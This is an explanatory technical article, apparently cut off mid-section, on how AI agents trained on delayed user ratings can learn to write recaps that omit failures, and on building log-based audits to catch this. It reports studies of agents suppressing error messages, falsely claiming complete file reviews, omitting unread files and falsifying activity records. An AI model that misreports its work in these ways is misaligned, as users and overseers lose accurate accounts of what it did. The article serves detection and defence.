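# Detecting and preventing selective recaps when AI agents are trained on delayed user ratings

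## How an agent's recap can bias a later rating

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps by reading files, calling other software, sending messages and responding to the results. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Users give most of this feedback while they are still looking at the answer. For work with consequences, such as sending an invoice or choosing a supplier, an immediate score is partly a guess about how things will turn out. Some training schemes therefore ask users for a delayed rating, given after the consequences have had time to appear.

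By the time users rate a month of an agent's work, they have forgotten much of it. An obvious remedy is to first show them a recap of the work and its results. It is convenient to have the agent write this recap, since it did the work and writes quickly. But the rating is then used to train the agent, so the recap influences the score that shapes the agent's future behaviour, including how it writes recaps.

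A recap can contain false claims, which are statements that the log contradicts. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, keeps this log of tool calls, outputs and state changes. A recap can also be selective, meaning that every statement in it is true but it omits failures more often than comparable successes. A checker can find false claims by comparing each sentence with the log, but this doesn't detect selective omissions, which can only be found with a separate account of what happened. Omissions are also easier to excuse, because every summary leaves things out and a user who notices a gap may well attribute it to brevity.

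### One training episode, from work to update

For example, an AI agent might handle 40 invoicing jobs in a month for the owner of a small firm. For each job, it pulls hours from a timesheet, fills in a template, applies discounts and sends the invoice. Thirty customers receive a correct invoice, and the other ten jobs go wrong. Over the following weeks, the owner finds out about six of the ten because customers complain about a wrong amount or a missing document. The owner doesn't hear about the other four, perhaps because those invoices charged too little and the customers had no reason to complain.

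At the end of the month, the assistant writes its recap, and the owner reads it and gives a score out of ten. The training algorithm uses this score as the reward for the whole episode and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions and words that came before high scores more probable, including the words of the recap. A single score doesn't show how many points came from accurate invoices and how many came from a flattering summary.

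An agent can learn to leave failures out of its recaps without planning to. Recaps vary from one episode to the next, and if those that happen to skip failures get higher ratings, the training update favours skipping failures. This can happen whenever some recaps raise ratings more than others for reasons unrelated to the work. Whether it happens in real training runs is an empirical question, covered in "Testing whether training taught the omission".

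### The case for waiting

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed argument for delaying ratings in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). They worry that a user who rates a conversation immediately is rating a forecast, which the AI's own words can inflate. For example, a shopping chatbot that calls a television suitable can get a good rating before the user has tried it.

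They put this in terms of two values. Let *s* be the state of the world at the end of the conversation (which features the television really has), let *z* be the user's state of mind at that moment, and let EU(*s*, *z*) be the utility that the user can expect from then on: a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The definitions then differ only in where *s* comes from:

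- Foresight value: the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over states drawn from the user's belief, *b*(*s* | *z*).
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(*s*, *z*) over states drawn from a world model, *P*(*s* | *w*), where *w* is the internal state of that model.

A world model here predicts what happens next, and in practice it can be another language model. The belief *b* depends on *z*, which the chatbot has shaped during the conversation. The distribution *P* depends on *w* instead, and a developer can prevent the conversation from affecting *w* by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong about televisions, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

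A theorem gives another reason to wait longer. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of behaving is off by at most γ^(*N*+1) times the range of the reward, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that span one unit, the bound is 9 at *N* = 0, which is the case Liang and colleagues say describes ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 1.1 at 20 steps and below 0.05 at 50. The theorem assumes that the evaluator has the whole sequence of consequences in view when judging. For a person looking back on a month, that assumption becomes less realistic as *N* grows.

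Having people live with bad purchases to produce training data would be slow and ethically awkward, so the experiments simulated the consequences. A chatbot advised a simulated customer on shopping in an online marketplace, choosing a restaurant or choosing an online course. The chatbot saw a table with the price and eight features of three options. The customer could not see the feature table and had to ask. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta, served as the chatbot, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model. The team collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each task. Under immediate feedback, the customer judged straight after the conversation and decision. Under "partial hindsight", it first learned something about how the choice had turned out. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something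 that lacked the required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

Llama-2-7B earned higher ratings but served customers worse when trained on immediate feedback than when trained with partial hindsight. With immediate feedback and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it ended with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model itself served as the world model and so predicted outcomes less accurately.

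The team then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had to find a product with a required feature. They consulted one of the two models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
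|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. This strongly supports asking late, though the conditions were favourable. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so participants did not have to rely on memory, and the experimenters supplied the news about the product.

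### What an agent-written recap changes

Liang and colleagues' argument for hindsight requires the outcome information to be independent of what the AI tells the user. An agent-written recap breaks that condition because the owner learns about the outcomes at least partly from the agent.

In the notation above, the owner at the end of the month judges by a belief *b*(*s* | *z*, *m*), where *m* is the recap. This judgment has the same form as a foresight value because it depends on a belief that the agent's output can change, even though the belief is now about the past. Waiting removes the need to predict, but the owner's judgment still depends on what the agent writes, so the old incentive to influence that belief can return through the recap.

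A recap only partly separates the rating from the actual results, because the user usually has other evidence. A business owner, for example, also has a bank statement and an inbox full of complaints, which the agent didn't write. A slanted recap has little effect when the user sees most results directly. But if the agent works in the background, on tasks whose results appear slowly or in places the user seldom looks, the recap may be almost the only source of information.

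One failure in the RLHS experiments shows how accurate but incomplete outcome information can hide a bad recommendation. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight called A the only option that met the requirement and did not mention B, and the customer bought A. Partial hindsight reveals nothing about products the customer did not buy, so this customer would have found the racks adjustable and had no cause for complaint. Liang and colleagues describe the case as withholding information, but the chatbot also made a false claim. Real cases mix omissions and false claims like this, so an audit that counts only one of them will misjudge the recap.

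A recap can raise a delayed rating in three ways. It can remind the user of successes they had forgotten, weaken their memory of jobs it doesn't mention, and leave them unaware of failures they never saw. Experiments on human memory are relevant to the first two, and a theory of training under partial observation is relevant to the third.

### Reminding and forgetting

When a person recalls some items, related items they didn't recall become harder to remember than if they had recalled nothing. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. In the socially shared form, a speaker's recall causes this forgetting in a listener. In a short review, *Memory's Malleability*, Brown, Kouri and Hirst (2012) attribute this to the listener silently retrieving the memories along with the speaker.

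Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, introduced the social version by adapting a laboratory procedure for individuals. Two people study the same material, such as pairs of a category and one of its members ("animals – mouse"). In the practice phase, the speaker recalls some members of some categories while the listener checks the speaker's accuracy. Both then take a memory test on everything. The test compares unmentioned items from the practised categories with items from categories that never came up. If the listener remembers the unmentioned items from practised categories less well, the speaker's selective recall has made the listener more likely to forget them. Cuc and colleagues found this effect with word pairs, with stories and in free conversation. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), in *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation*, found it in people's memories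 of the September 11 attacks, where it appeared as slower responses in a recognition test, even though speaker and listener had lived through different events.

If the same effect occurs in the invoicing month, a recap of well-handled invoices would make the botched ones harder for the owner to remember. Later experiments give several reasons to doubt that it does.

The effect may be confined to memories that come to mind easily. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pairs of students with strong items, which people think of quickly when they hear the category, and weak items, which they don't. Listeners forgot unmentioned strong items, an effect of about half a standard deviation, but showed no such loss for weak ones. A second experiment, in which everyone studied the lists twice, found the same pattern.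 The researchers interpret this as support for inhibition, the theory that the mind suppresses competing memories during recall, since weak items don't compete and so wouldn't need to be suppressed. If they are right, and if the effect holds for events at work, a selective recap would be most likely to make users forget vivid failures.

A written recap may make an owner forget what it omits only if the owner checks it against memory. In *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 28 students watched another person's answers appear as typed text and judged whether each word had been on the list they had studied. The students forgot related words that the other person had left out, but this forgetting did not appear when they studied half the words again instead. An owner who skims a recap is closer to the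 restudy condition than one who asks whether each reported event really happened.

Evidence is mixed on whether the speaker must be present for forgetting to occur. *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?* (Zhu and Zhang, 2021) found equal forgetting whether the speaker sat opposite the listener or appeared on video, but it also reports an earlier study in which audio recordings caused no forgetting. The speaker in these experiments was always human, either a participant or an experimenter's assistant posing as one. Whether people also recall along with a software agent's summary remains open.

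A recap's effect on memory can depend on how soon the user rates after reading it and how long after the events it arrives. Chen and colleagues tested the same people again the next day and found that the forgetting had gone, but a user typically rates right after reading. Abel and Bäuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, varied how easily listeners could get back to the mental setting in which they had learned a list of words. When that setting was still accessible, a speaker's selective recall cut listeners' recall of the words the speaker left out from 35.6% to 16.3%. When an instruction to forget the list had made the setting hard to reach, hearing the speaker raised recall of those words from 17.5% to 27.5%. Abel and Bäuml suggest that a few retrieved items bring back the setting, which then brings back the rest. A long delay between study and test produced the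 same reversal, so a recap of successes that arrives a month after the events might help a user remember a failure it doesn't mention.

The evidence for reminding is stronger than the evidence for forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants remembered mentioned words better than comparable unmentioned ones after checking somebody else's answers, after plain restudy, and on the following day, when the advantage was between 8 and 18 percentage points. The advantage persisted under both conditions that eliminated the forgetting. Reminding is therefore the effect to expect from a written recap of old events. Forgetting may also occur, but nobody has measured its size or even its direction in this setting.

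### Failures the user never saw

Memory plays no part in the remaining route. The owner cannot recall the four undercharged invoices because the owner never knew of them.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Each full sequence of events has a true return *G*, its real worth to the evaluator. The evaluator uses partial observations to form a belief about what happened, then scores the sequence based on that belief. The average return the evaluator assigns is *G*_obs. Standard RLHF trains the system to maximise *G*_obs, which measures how good the events look. When *G*_obs exceeds *G*, the difference is the overestimation error.

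A policy (a way of behaving) shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the evaluator overestimates it by more on average and also rates it higher. It shows overjustification, a related failure, if the evaluator underestimates it by less but it actually performs worse. An example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what comes next.

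Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a truly best policy that the evaluator would rate lower. In such cases, training ends with behaviour that hides bad news or puts too much effort into displaying good news.

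In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only the terminal log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log shows nothing about the second installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and suppressed the error. An evaluator who thinks suppression is unlikely scores that log higher than one that shows an error, so training teaches the agent to discard errors. Once the evaluator's suspicion of missing output passes the threshold that the theory predicts, the agent learns to log normally instead. In another example, the policy learns to hide bad luck that it could not control. The invoicing equivalent would be a recap that omits a failed delivery even when the customer's mail server caused the failure.

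The best objection to this concern is that users may learn to discount selective recaps. An owner who knows that the assistant never reports failures would see 12 successes listed from 40 jobs and wonder about the other 28. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would score it correctly on average no matter how little was visible. But this result assumes exact knowledge of a policy that training keeps changing. The developer also can't always correct afterwards for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four simulated tests, a learning procedure that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the right behaviour in three. In the other, it still learned to discard errors, because the scores did not contain enough information to distinguish a good outcome with errors suppressed from a good outcome without suppression.

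The theorem does not directly cover agent-written recaps. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They mention but do not analyze an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely claims the assets are growing. Letting the agent directly influence the observations would seem to give it more ways to bias the rating, but they did not prove this.

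### The invoicing month in numbers

We can use the assistant's month to estimate how much each route contributes. Suppose the owner's rating is ten times the share of successes among the jobs they have in mind when asked. Without a recap, the owner recalls half of the 30 successes and half of the 6 failures that came to light. That is 15 successes and 3 failures, so the rating is 10 × 15/18, or 8.3. With a recap, the owner is certain to have in mind every job they read about in it.

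| What the owner reads before rating | Successes in mind | Failures in mind | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 15 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 12 successes, no failures; recall of other jobs stays at 50% | 21 | 3 | 8.75 |
| The same recap; recall of other jobs falls to 40% | 19.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| All 30 successes and the 6 failures already seen | 30 | 6 | 8.3 |
| A complete recap | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |

Most of the recap's effect comes from reminding the owner of successes, which adds about 0.42 points to the rating. The induced forgetting adds another 0.14, but it would not change the rating without a recap. If recall of every job fell to 40% and there were no recap, the owner would remember 12 successes and 2.4 failures, and the rating would stay at 8.3. The recap would also raise the rating without the forgetting. If recall of unmentioned jobs instead rose, as the reversal found by Abel and Bäuml suggests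 for old events, to 60%, the rating would still be 8.6. Under these assumptions, a selective recap produces a higher rating than no recap unless the owner remembers every unmentioned job that he or she knew about.

The four unseen failures explain why 8.3 is too high. If the owner had known about all ten failures, they would have recalled five of them and, without a recap, given a rating of 7.5, which is the true share of successes. Comparing users who read the agent's recap with users who read none (the "recap lift" of "Randomly withholding recaps to measure their effect on ratings") would detect the rise from 8.3 to 8.9 but not the larger gap between 7.5 and 8.3, because neither group knows about those four failures. The recap that lists all 30 successes and the six known failures also leaves the rating at 8.3. It would seem fair to the owner, but it is still selective because it omits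 the other four failures.

The most important assumption is that the owner remembers successes and failures equally well, though people tend to remember complaints better. An owner who recalls all six known failures but only half of the successes would give 7.1 without a recap, which is lower than the assistant deserves. An honest, complete recap would raise the rating to 7.5, so a higher rating after a recap doesn't prove the recap was slanted. A selective recap would still produce a higher rating than the honest one, at 7.8.

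In training, an assistant can probably raise its rating much more easily by leaving a paragraph out of its recap than by fixing its failures. In the table, switching from the complete recap to the selective one raises the rating by almost 1.4 points. To gain as much while reporting everything, the assistant would have to get 35 or 36 jobs right instead of 30, which means fixing more than half of its failures.

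These numbers are all invented, and they leave out the possibility that the owner discovers the omission and gives a lower rating because of it. If discovery lowered the rating by four points, the selective recap would still score better on average than the complete one as long as the chance of discovery stayed below about 35%. An owner who doesn't notice the undercharged invoices until the following quarter has already given the 8.9, so the update rewards the omission unless a later rating also reaches the training algorithm.

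## Building a record of failures from the logs

To find what a recap omits, an auditor needs an event list of the successes, failures and open risks in the period the user will rate. A person or program that has not seen the recap needs to compile this list from the log. For the invoicing month, the list should include the four undercharged invoices.

An auditor who reads the recap first tends to look for the events it mentions and adopt its descriptions of them. It is safer to define the categories, extract the events, grade their importance and have people check a sample before anyone opens the recap.

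### Choosing the categories

| Category | What belongs in it | Example from the invoicing month |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The final state matches the request | A customer receives a correct invoice |
| Failed | The result is missing or wrong | An invoice charges too little |
| Partly done | Some required parts exist and others don't | The amount is right but the timesheet is not attached |
| Repaired after failure | The agent made an error and fixed it | The agent replaces a wrong invoice the same day |
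| Harm or cost to the user | The work caused a loss of its own | One customer receives another customer's hours |
| Unresolved risk | Nothing has gone wrong yet, but it could | The mail server never confirmed delivery |

One job can produce several events. If a correct invoice goes to the wrong person, the list should contain both a success and a harm. Each category needs a written definition, with an example that fits and a near miss that doesn't. It also helps to include an "other" category for events that nobody expected, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

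### Extracting events from the log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, constraints and tools the agent received. The execution is the sequence of actions, results and error messages, and the outputs are the final product and any grading of it. An auditor needs all three. Without the agent's instructions on discounts, for example, an auditor can't tell whether a 10% discount was a mistake.

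The easiest records to extract are those that software can read directly, such as error codes, delivery receipts and the final contents of a database. Logs often also contain the agent's running commentary, which only shows what the agent claims happened. If the agent reports sending an invoice, for example, the auditor should look for the mail server's response.

Other events require interpretation. Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with written grading instructions. In their worked example, they wanted to know how often agents refused to attempt cybersecurity exercises. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed many that the models phrased differently. They replaced the search with a language-model scanner that sorted each log into one of four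 grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

Language-model scanners also make mistakes. They overlook material in the middle of long logs, report content that isn't there, and sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise splitting long logs into pieces, stating clearly that the scanner's job is to grade, and requiring it to explain its grade and cite the relevant passage. They also removed incomplete runs from their own data. An auditor of recaps should keep these, since a recap might well omit a job that crashed halfway.

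People then check a sample of the logs without seeing the scanner's answers. The sample has to include logs in which the scanner found nothing, or the check can't reveal missed failures. Even if the reviewers find no missed failures in the sample, there could still be many in the remaining logs. Suppose a scanner finds 40 failures and passes 1,000 other jobs, and a reviewer checks 100 of those 1,000 and finds no failures. The true rate of missed failures could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean almost 30 more failures.

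### Reading thousands of logs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early large-scale attempt to build a record of failures from agents' logs. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examined 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises. Many transcripts were as long as a novel. Pass rates had shown how often the agents failed but not why, and agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they misreport progress or omit important information.

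The transcripts contained several kinds of failure. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several gave up on difficult tasks and said in some form, in about 30% of their messages, that the task was unsolvable. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn. An event list that recorded only "failed" would lose these differences, and a user might judge giving up differently from trying and running into an obstacle.

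In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine sets of tasks, producing 2.5 billion tokens of logs. They analysed 1,634 transcripts from three of the task sets with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search logs for behaviour described in a rubric. Their rubrics covered violated instructions, tool failures, self-correction, attempts to verify results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

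They also read a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many events the tool missed, which matters more when the aim is to catch omissions.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The event list should include these failures and record the cause in a separate column. Lang and colleagues showed theoretically that training can teach an agent to hide failures caused by bad luck as well as its own mistakes, and the user needs to know that an invoice is missing regardless of who is at fault.

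### Repairs, repeats and late consequences

In two of the task sets that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they completed the task. If every such error counted as a failure, the list would be full of trivial events, and any readable recap would appear to hide most of them. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, so a repair can even be a good sign.

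A workable rule is to list a repaired error only if it reached somebody outside the agent's workspace, wasted a noticeable amount of the user's time or money, or left something changed after the repair. Auditors would then leave out a database query that failed once and worked on the second attempt, but include a wrong invoice that the agent replaced an hour later, because the customer saw both versions. Reasonable auditors could choose a different rule, so they should calculate their results with and without repaired errors.

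When several errors share a cause, the auditor can count either the affected jobs or the causes. Suppose the four undercharged invoices all came from one outdated hourly rate. The month then has ten failures counted by job, but seven counted by cause. If a recap mentions only the six failures the owner already knew about, its disclosure rate (the share of listed events that it mentions) is 60% by job and 86% by cause.

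Counting jobs is usually better than counting causes because it treats successes and failures alike. Thirty correct invoices might share a single cause, such as a working template, but few auditors would count them as one success. The auditor can record shared causes in a separate column and merge repetitions only within a job, so 200 retries of a broken command in one job count as one event.

Some consequences never reach the log, such as a customer's complaint in the owner's inbox or a late payment on a bank statement. The auditor should set a follow-up period in advance and count it from the day each job finished. If the auditor instead checks every job at the end of the month, an invoice sent on the 2nd has had four weeks to draw a complaint and one sent on the 29th has had only a day or two, so the later invoice can look better even if the work was no better.

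To find undercharges, the auditor also has to recalculate a random sample of invoices from the timesheets, including those that nobody complained about. The auditor should mark jobs that had neither a complaint nor a check as "unknown" instead of "succeeded". Each late event needs two dates, one for when it happened and one for when the agent could have learned of it, because a recap written on the 30th can't mention a complaint that arrived on the 5th of the next month.

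### Grading importance without seeing the recap

Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks the user's credit card details can both score zero on a task. An event list has the same weakness if it weights all failures equally. A recap that mentions nine misspelled names but omits one leaked card number would count as disclosing 90% of the failures.

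Three levels may be enough. A minor event makes no practical difference to the user. A moderate one costs time or money but is easy to put right. A severe one is irreversible, affects other people or requires the user to act soon. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organisation deploying an agent knows best which failures matter, since it knows its customers and its legal duties. The invoicing firm's owner should therefore help to write the definitions. (CTXGAP, covered in "Requiring the agent to disclose its failures", has importance levels of its own.)

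Graders should work from short, neutral descriptions in random order. They shouldn't see the recap, because if it described a wrong total as "a small formatting issue", they might well grade the error as minor. They should also grade successes on the same scale, based on how much depended on the job, so that the audit can compare how often the recap mentions successes and failures of similar importance. For example, a wrong $5,000 invoice should be compared with a correct $5,000 invoice, not a correct $50 one.

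### Deterministic checks

An auditor can decide what counts as a failure by running a fixed calculation, planting faults with known answers, or asking a reader to judge. The calculation takes the least effort. For example, a program can multiply hours by the hourly rate, subtract the discount, and compare the result with the invoice, and it gives the same answer every time.

An automated check may also give the same wrong answer every time. τ-Bench Airline is a widely used test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, and a program compares the agent's actions with an expected set. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks solved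 on all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

In a recap audit, a faulty check adds false failures to the event list. An honest recap would omit them and so look selective. To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues started with those that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse. They then had language models review the logs and checked each suspect task by hand. An auditor can use the same warning signs to find bad invoice checks.

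### Planted defects and OverclaimBench

A planted defect is a fault that the auditor deliberately puts into the material, so the auditor knows its location and the correct response in advance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) combined planted defects with deterministic checks in OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Each task asked an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief that included how it scoped the review.

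| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | 4 | Software stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check | 221 | 4 | A payment function checks permission for the first account only |
| Proof review | 240 | 3 | A mathematical proof contains a wrong step |
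| Sprint planning | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Before running any agent, the researchers recorded every file and line needed to identify each defect. They then confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it no longer did so once they fixed the defect, and that it could not find the defect when any required file was missing. These checks guard against defects that are impossible to find and against reviewers that report defects in files that have none.

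The study ran each of twelve models, eight proprietary and four with openly available weights, 20 times per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. All the files in each scenario fitted within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so a lack of space could not explain why those models left files unread.

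A program counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file, not just the filename. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For each of these runs, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final report alongside the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap, omitted it or claimed a full review.

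| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader through a false claim or an omission. In one release check, the agent truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. It missed two of the four defects, one of them in an unopened file.

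Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, so the false claims concealed real failures. Agents that admitted gaps missed defects at an even higher rate, but they had warned their readers. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find, so the table does not show that honest agents do worse work.

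A second experiment, with 1,200 runs, compared agents required to use subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work) with agents prohibited from using them. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. With fewer incomplete reviews, the number of misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183. But agents that still left files unread were less likely to say so, and the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

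These rates depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Agents can also touch a file without reading much of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. The language-model judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, but this consistency doesn't establish that people would agree with it. The experiment also measured reports written straight after the work, with no user ratings, so it provides evidence that agents omit information but not that they learned to do so.

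An agent that doesn't report a defect may have missed it rather than hidden it. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Some agents that saw a faulty proof restated the bad step correctly and approved the proof, apparently without noticing the fault. An unreported defect should still go in the event list as a failure, because the user received a bad review, but the entry should also record whether the log shows that the agent knew about the defect.

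The invoicing firm could do something similar with a test copy of its records. It might duplicate a row in one timesheet, note the correct total, and check whether the assistant bills the customer twice. Planted defects measure how well the audit catches the kinds of faults someone thought to plant, but not how often those faults occur in real work.

### Expert and model readers

Identifying some failures requires judging what a report means. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. Each analysis depends on earlier checks. For example, if a measuring instrument is unreliable, conclusions about variation in the product are invalid. A "no-go" decision is a point where a check has failed and the agent should stop or take another route.

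An automatic scorer marked an agent wrong if it ran a forbidden calculation, even if its report never used the result. To learn what the agents concluded in their reports, the researchers asked three certified quality-control experts to review 60 decisions from 11 agents without knowing which agent had made each one. Forty were no-go decisions, and the other 20 were points in the same workflows where the agent should have continued.

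Of the 32 no-go decisions the scorer marked wrong, 17 led to reports that asserted a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. The experts also found one bad report among the eight decisions the scorer marked right. After weighting the sample to represent all the no-go decisions these agents reached, Peng and colleagues estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of those decisions (95% interval 31% to 61%).

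The experts sometimes disagreed. Their kappa, a common measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.72 for whether a report asserted a forbidden conclusion and 0.56 for whether it recommended a forbidden action. Auditors who relied on different experts would therefore get somewhat different event lists.

Three language models then answered the same questionnaire on the same 60 decisions. In this table, sensitivity is the share of no-go reports the experts judged bad that the model also flagged, and specificity is the share they judged acceptable that the model did not flag.

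| Reader | Kappa with expert majority | No-go reports flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | – | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.53 | 72% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.60 | 52% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 0.26 | 30% | 0.39 | 0.77 |

Depending on the reader, an audit would have found bad reports in 30% to 72% of cases. In principle, an auditor can correct for a reader's known errors. If *q* is the share of reports that the reader flags, the true share of bad reports is (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The denominator is 0.50 for GPT-6-astra but 0.16 for Gemini-3.1-pro. With the weaker reader, an error of 5 percentage points in *q* becomes an error of about 31 points in the corrected estimate, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity.

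All three model readers agreed on 34 of the 60 decisions, and their shared verdict matched the experts' in 88% of those cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that an auditor could accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to experts, which would roughly halve the human reading but leave about one error in eight among the accepted verdicts. They consider this accurate enough for sorting cases but not for estimating how often failures occur.

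It makes sense for a recap audit to check tasks with definite answers by calculation and to have experts review severe or disputed events. Language models can search the remaining logs for possible failures. Planting defects lets auditors estimate how many faults the audit misses.

### Keeping the log complete and out of the agent's reach

An event list is only as reliable as the log it comes from. Investigators have found AI agents falsifying records of their own activity. If the agent can edit the log, training on ratings could favour falsifying it, just as it could favour omitting failures from the recap.

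In DMAIC-Bench, a separate program released the data and recorded each release, and the correct answers were kept in an environment the agents could not reach. The agents also wrote traces of their own work. In 174 errors, the agent's trace listed a correctly computed, failed check before the forbidden analysis. Peng and colleagues could not establish whether the agent had ignored this warning or had not looked at the result before continuing, because the separate program did not record calculations inside the agent's workspace and one script could run both the check and the analysis.

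The software around the agent should record each command and its output as they occur, along with the state of any files or accounts the command changed. It should number the entries and write them to storage the agent can't alter or delete. It should also record subagents' commands, since their failures may never appear in the main agent's log. If entry numbers are missing, the auditor should treat that period as unknown rather than assume it had no failures.

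Outside records provide a further check on the log. If the mail provider's records show 41 invoices sent in the month and the log shows 40, the auditor should find the missing invoice before comparing anything with the recap.

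## Measuring what recaps leave out

Once the event list is final, the auditor can open the recap and count how many of the listed successes and failures it mentions. The result depends on what counts as a mention, which successes the auditor compares with which failures, and how accurately a person or program matches listed events to the recap.

### From the recap to the disclosure gap

The auditor first splits the recap into statements that each make one checkable claim. "I sent 40 invoices and fixed a problem with the discounts" becomes two statements. The auditor keeps a statement about a group of events whole and notes how many events it covers.

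The auditor then checks each event on the list to see whether any statement in the recap reports it. Starting from the events is better because an auditor who starts from the statements may overlook an event that the recap leaves out.

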